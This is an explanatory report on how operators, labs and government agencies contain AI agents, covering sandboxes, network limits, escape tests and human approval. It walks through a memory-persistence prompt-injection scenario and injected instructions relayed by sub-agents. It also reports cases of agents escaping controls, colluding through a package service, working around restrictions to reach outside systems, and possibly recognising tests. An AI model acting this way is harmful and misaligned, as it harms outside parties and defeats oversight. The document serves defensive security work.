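It would be safer to match isolation to the supervision a person actually gives. A developer who reads every command may manage with a light sandbox, but needs a stronger one when they turn off approval prompts or go home for the night. Anthropic offers a container in which Claude Code can run unattended. An operator could allow users to turn off prompts only inside such a container.

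Experts have reasons to object to strict isolation. It takes time to configure and blocks some legitimate work, and they can check software after the agent has finished by running tests and reviewing the changes before release. Checking afterward works less well in fields such as law or medicine, where Anthropic notes that verifying an agent's output may take considerable effort. It also comes too late if the agent has already sent out a password.

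### Memory that outlasts a session

A person who supervises one session may miss an attack that takes effect in another. Anthropic lists saved memory, instruction files, shared folders and the stored state of scheduled agents as places where injected text can persist.

Suppose the shop's overnight agent reads a supplier's web page where hidden text tells it to remember a new address for invoices. The agent saves the address, does nothing else unusual that night, and sends an invoice there two weeks later. A developer reviewing the first session would see an ordinary note, and one reviewing the second would see the agent following its own records. Zhang and colleagues warn that such delayed attacks can get past safety filters that look only for immediate harm.

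Memory also makes a small repeated risk more serious. If the agent has a 0.1% chance each night of saving a malicious note, the chance that it saves at least one over 30 nights is about 3%. A saved note can affect every later night until someone finds and deletes it, whereas without memory the effect would be limited to one night.

Anthropic expects more products to need classifiers that check saved text when a session starts. Operators could also let unattended agents propose notes but require a person to approve each note before later sessions load it. That would take far less time than approving every command, though the person would still have to recognise a bad note.

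### Groups of agents

Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that people increasingly give work to agents that delegate dozens of tasks to sub-agents. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* that a single position on an autonomy scale cannot describe running many agents at once.

The scale by Feng and colleagues has a related problem, because its "user" can be another AI agent. A sub-agent that checks every step with the agent that assigned its work has low autonomy on that scale, even if no person is watching either of them. An operator deciding on containment needs to know what the people in the system do.

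Sub-agents can make a system safer. The shop's main agent could have a sub-agent read the courier's website and return only a delivery date, so malicious text on the site never reaches the main agent. But Anthropic warns that an agent may trust a sub-agent's report more than the website itself. If the report can contain free text, an attacker's instruction on the website could pass through the sub-agent and seem more trustworthy to the main agent. A harness that accepts only a valid date from the sub-agent would prevent this.

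Zhang and colleagues add that agents can collude, pass harmful instructions to one another, and set off chains of failures that fixing individual agents cannot prevent. OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face through a shared package service, even though OpenAI meant them to work alone.

Copies of the same model also tend to share weaknesses. Suppose 100 agents read the same malicious page, and each has a 0.1% chance of obeying it. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one agent obeys is 9.5%, and usually only one does. If all the agents react identically, the chance falls to 0.1%, but then all 100 obey. The average number of agents that obey is the same in both cases, but a failure can do far more damage when they all obey at once, so an operator should avoid giving every agent access to the same critical system.

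A person supervising more agents also has less time for each one. If 100 agents each ask for approval once every ten minutes, the approver receives 600 requests an hour, or one every six seconds. Few people could judge unfamiliar commands at that speed, so the operator would have to run fewer agents, require approval only for a few serious actions, or rely on limits that need no approver.

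## Published rules for choosing a tier

Several organisations have published rules for deciding how strongly to contain an agent. They agree that containment should get stronger as risk rises, but they judge risk by different signs and leave the decision to different people.

### UK AISI's three axes

UK AISI released the Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit in August 2025, together with a protocol for choosing a sandbox. The toolkit adds sandboxes to Inspect, the institute's open-source software for testing models. UK AISI classifies isolation along three separate axes:

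- *Tooling* covers which tools the model may use and whether it can run code.
- *Host* covers how well the sandbox prevents the model from escaping to the machine underneath or damaging it.
- *Network* covers which outside systems the model can reach, including the internet.

Because the tooling, host and network axes are separate, a tester can fit the sandbox to the evaluation. A test of chemistry knowledge may not require the model to run code, so the tester can withhold the tools for doing so and worry less about the other two axes. A hacking test does require the model to run code, so the tester has to rely on the host and network axes.

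The toolkit offers three kinds of sandbox. Docker Compose runs a few containers and is the easiest to start with, Kubernetes manages larger groups of containers, and Proxmox provides virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. In each case, Inspect, the controlling program, runs outside the sandbox and sends commands in. UK AISI was already considering the risk that an agent might attack Inspect through that connection.

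Under this approach, a more capable model or a higher-stakes evaluation calls for a stronger sandbox. A senior responsible owner and a technical lead decide for each evaluation, based on its risks.

The institute's own incident in July 2026 shows why the axes need separate grades. The evaluation was strict on the host axis because the agents ran in virtual machines, which they never tried to leave. It was loose on the network axis, and the agents took all their unsanctioned actions over the internet. A single grade of "strong isolation" would have hidden the weak network controls.

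The incident also exposed a weakness in rules that depend on capability, which work only if someone reviews earlier decisions when a new model arrives. UK AISI had written a year earlier that more capable models need more secure sandboxes, yet it kept an old decision about internet access while the models improved.

AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and is now building them into its cyber ranges. Staff must now justify giving an evaluation internet access, which was previously the default unless somebody objected. The institute is also adding checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. Its later Engineering Playbook, a guide for other organisations that test models, includes a layer called "Isolate", which AISI describes as matching containment to the risk of the work.

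METR's evaluation platform, Hawk, enforces part of METR's rule by refusing to run any configuration that connects one service to the network and leaves the setting for another blank. This prevents a forgotten line from opening network access unnoticed. The sandbox's network rules do not apply to tools that run on the model provider's servers, such as web search, so in *Hardening high risk evals* METR treats switching one on as granting network access. It advises leaving these tools off in high-risk evaluations unless the evaluation is about them. CoSAI's test, in which agents reached outside websites through the model service, supports this precaution.

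### Anthropic's rules for outside evaluators

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic published a set of practices for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. It admitted it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. As part of a company-wide security drive since April, Anthropic had already set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, but it said the drive had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

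Whether these rules apply depends on the type of work. They apply in full wherever a partner runs cyber evaluations with its own harness, sandbox or agents, and they don't apply to customers who use models with the safeguards on. Anthropic singles out cyber evaluations because they reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and because evaluators run them many thousands of times.

Each requirement corresponds to something that went wrong in 2026.

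| What Anthropic asks of evaluators | A related failure |
|---|---|
| A hardened sandbox with no internet by default, connected only to the model's own service, with the access keys kept outside | Models that were supposed to be offline reached real companies |
| A check of this configuration before every evaluation | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had checked all the routes out |
| A supervised attempt by the model to break out of the sandbox | OpenAI's agents found unknown flaws in a package service |
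| Confirmation that the task can be solved | Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to finish |
| A statement in every prompt of the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries | Anthropic's prompts had not specified which systems were in scope |
| Live monitoring that alerts a person and ends a run that goes out of scope | Models attacked outsiders for hours while nobody watched |

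Anthropic also asks evaluators to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). The instruction still applies if the firewall turns out to be open, but the claim would then be false.

In the break-out test, the model first studies the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The sandbox has no internet connection during the test and ideally sits inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends testing at length, because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs.

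A short calculation shows why length matters. If a model fails to escape in *n* independent attempts, the highest escape rate still compatible with that result (at 95% confidence) is roughly

p ≈ 3 / n

Ten failed attempts are therefore weak evidence, because they are compatible with an escape rate as high as 26% (the approximation is poor for small numbers). After 300 failed attempts, the upper limit on the escape rate is about 1%. If the model then tried to escape in ten of 1,000 evaluation runs, the chance of at least one escape would be no more than about 10%. A new model would need a new test, since it might be better at hacking and escape where the old one failed.

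When an evaluation needs internet access, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. This requires evidence about the monitoring, and a promise that the model is well behaved would not be enough.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules for themselves

Anthropic follows the same practices in its own cyber evaluations. It also moved the high-risk internal evaluations to stronger isolation and has its unreleased models attack its virtualisation software to find flaws.

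For training, Anthropic instead paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and built a classifier to catch escape attempts in them. It had to modify the classifier so that training would not teach a model to evade it. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments remained paused until a person could review them.

For everyday internal work, Anthropic bases containment on an agent's autonomy. Its most autonomous internal agents run in a sandbox or under auto mode's classifier. Anthropic is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection.

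In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations because it had found that Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites. The August practices had allowed internet access with reliable monitoring.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack also strengthened several tiers. A flaw in the new microVMs would not automatically let an agent past the separate network limits around the sandbox and the cluster, and agents could no longer escape through the package service. Locking away the research model's weights contained it more completely than any sandbox, but also made it unusable.

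OpenAI and Anthropic both strengthened containment only after agents had reached outsiders, but they were solving somewhat different problems. OpenAI had to repair an environment it ran itself, where agents had broken through software. Anthropic's worst incidents took place in another company's environment, where nothing had blocked the agents, so it needed requirements it could give to a partner.

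### Government advice

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published guidance with five partner agencies, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The guidance starts with the task, recommending agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work, and warns against ever giving them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. It also suggests that organisations consider dropping a low-value process instead of automating it.

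Within those limits, the agencies recommend expanding an agent's access and autonomy in phases, with continuous evaluation to determine when to expand or withdraw them. At the shop, the agent might first fix tests on a copy of the project, then prepare changes for the developer to publish. It would probably never get direct control of the live checkout, because that is not a low-risk system.

The people who design or operate the system, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. They should classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The agencies' examples of actions that need approval include system resets, outgoing network connections and deleting critical records. Requests to delete logs should be quarantined until a person reviews them. This review could have stopped the insider who asked an agent to clean up the firewall logs.

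The agencies suggest requiring approval from several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and from a person as well for high-stakes actions. Approval by several agents helps only to the extent that the agents differ, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Human approval works only if requests are rare enough that the person still reads each one.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre followed with interim advice on 20 August, prompted by the summer's incidents. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that an organisation should first decide how much autonomy the agent needs and how much risk it is willing to accept. If the consequences of a failure would exceed that risk, the organisation should add safeguards beyond those built into the model. The centre provides a four-level scale for network limits and a similar one for isolating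 the computer.

| | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Unrestricted access | No outside network, with the model hosted locally |
| Computer | The agent runs alongside other work, without isolation | Dedicated hardware, separate from other work |

These scales resemble UK AISI's network and host axes. The highest network level is stricter than Anthropic's requirement for evaluators, which permits a connection to the model's service. The shop could reach that level only with a model that runs on its own machines, which rules out models available only through a company's servers.

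The centre also treats supervision as a reason to change containment. Turner reports that it suggests running early experiments during office hours, then extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. Operators should always be able to halt an agent at once, which may mean stopping the program and also cutting its network access and its connection to the model. At the shop, stopping the harness on the developer's laptop might leave a script running on a server, so the developer would also need a way to disconnect the server.

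According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC advises organisations to review regularly whether an agent's autonomy is still proportionate to the risk they accept. UK AISI would have benefited from such a review before July.

The joint guidance cites the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) mainly for its general security frameworks. The agencies recommend aligning controls for agents with NIST's zero trust architecture, in which a system checks every request, even one from inside the organisation's network. This suits agents well because a hijacked agent makes its requests from inside. But the architecture dates from 2020 and has no rule for when an operator should move an agent from a container to a virtual machine. The agencies describe the relevant standards as immature. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation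 has also adopted UK AISI's sandbox plugins for its own agent evaluations, with help from UK AISI.

### Who decides, and what is binding

| Rule | What calls for stronger containment | Who decides | Evidence expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's sandboxing approach | A more capable model or a higher-stakes evaluation | A senior owner and a technical lead | The evaluation's risks and, since July 2026, a reason for any internet access |
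| Anthropic's practices for evaluators | Cyber evaluations with reduced safeguards | Anthropic and the evaluator | A checked configuration, an escape test and a solvable task |
| Joint guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate | Riskier tasks and wider access | The system's designers and operators | Continuous evaluation as access expands |
| National Cyber Security Centre's interim advice, as Turner reports it | More autonomy, or consequences beyond the accepted risk | The organisation deploying the agent | An analysis of threats and controls that have proved effective |

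None of these rules is a law. In the joint guidance, the agencies describe their material as general and accept no liability for losses from relying on it. The National Cyber Security Centre intends to replace its interim advice with formal guidance. UK AISI uses its approach in its own work and offers it to others to adopt in whole or in part.

Anthropic's practices have the most force because the company controls access to its unreleased models. It asked every affected evaluator to commit to the practices and resumed outside cyber evaluations with them in place. An evaluator that refused would presumably lose access. Anthropic faces no comparable pressure in its own evaluations, where it both writes the rules and decides whether it has followed them.

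NVIDIA's AI Red Team calls three controls against prompt injection "mandatory": limits on outgoing traffic, a block on writing files outside the workspace, and a block on writing to configuration files anywhere. The team means that these controls stop the most serious attacks it has seen, but no customer has to adopt them. A fixed minimum has an advantage over a graded rule because an operator who underestimates a task's risk still gets the basic protections.

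Under nearly all these rules, the organisation that runs the agent also judges how risky the agent is. That organisation knows the work best, but it also pays for stronger containment, and outsiders may be harmed if its containment is too weak. For example, the maintainers of the open-source project that Mythos 5 attacked had no say in UK AISI's network settings.

### What stronger containment costs

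For evaluators, the most important drawback of sealing the network is the loss of realism. AISI wanted open internet access because it provides the conditions of a real attack and a way to download tools. The National Cyber Security Centre suggests loading tools and information in advance for especially risky work, but testers can load only what they anticipate needing.

Strict containment during testing can lower a model's measured capability, which could lead anyone who relies on that measurement to choose a sandbox that is too weak for the model in use. For example, a model might complete a cyber range in six of ten attempts with internet access, with three of those successes depending on a tool it found online. In a sealed range without that tool, it would succeed only three times. Fine-grained network controls may reduce this problem by letting the agent download tools without letting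 it post messages or upload files.

A sealed environment may also affect how a model behaves, since the lack of ordinary connections can be a clue that it is being tested. Opening the network doesn't necessarily solve this, because configuration data can still reveal the evaluator's identity, as it did to OpenClaw in AISI's experiment.

Stronger containment also slows work. During the security drive that began in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work. Evaluation and training were also paused after the July incidents. Evaluators also have to spend time on escape tests and configuration checks before they can measure anything.

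For ordinary users, the main drawback of containment is that agents become less useful. Under the joint guidance, organisations should put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency until security practices mature. If the shop followed this strictly, it would give up some of an agent's most valuable work, such as repairing a failed checkout at night. Anthropic tries to limit this loss by giving each product a different containment design to suit its audience. UK AISI's and Anthropic's accounts of their new measures don't estimate how much the restrictions reduce realism or useful work, so an operator cannot directly compare that loss with the harm prevented.

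### Whether anyone has tested the rules

UK AISI, Anthropic and the six agencies have not reported comparing similar agents with and without their rules, but there is evidence for some of the individual rules. In Siren, clear boundary rules made agents much less likely to reach outside a weak sandbox, which supports Anthropic's requirement to state the scope. AISI's SandboxEscapeBench supports using virtual machines for high-risk work, because models often broke out of badly configured containers. Human approval, which the government guidance relies on for serious actions, has weaker support. Only 13.6% of the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command, but they were answering many routine prompts, whereas the agencies want approval only where an error would have serious consequences.

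Testing a complete rule by counting serious incidents would take a very long time. Anthropic found four severe cases in about 481 million transcripts. If a new rule halved the rate, the next 481 million would contain about two, and a fall from four to two could easily be chance. Two faster tests would be to count attempts, or to weaken one barrier in a safe environment and measure how often the others hold.

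In their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend that operators regularly assess whether an agent can get around its safeguards. Yet they also write that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". This is a problem for their advice to expand autonomy on the basis of continuous evaluation, because an agent may pass only because it recognised the test or because the test left out the conditions in which it would fail. The agencies therefore advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to plan so that they can undo the damage.
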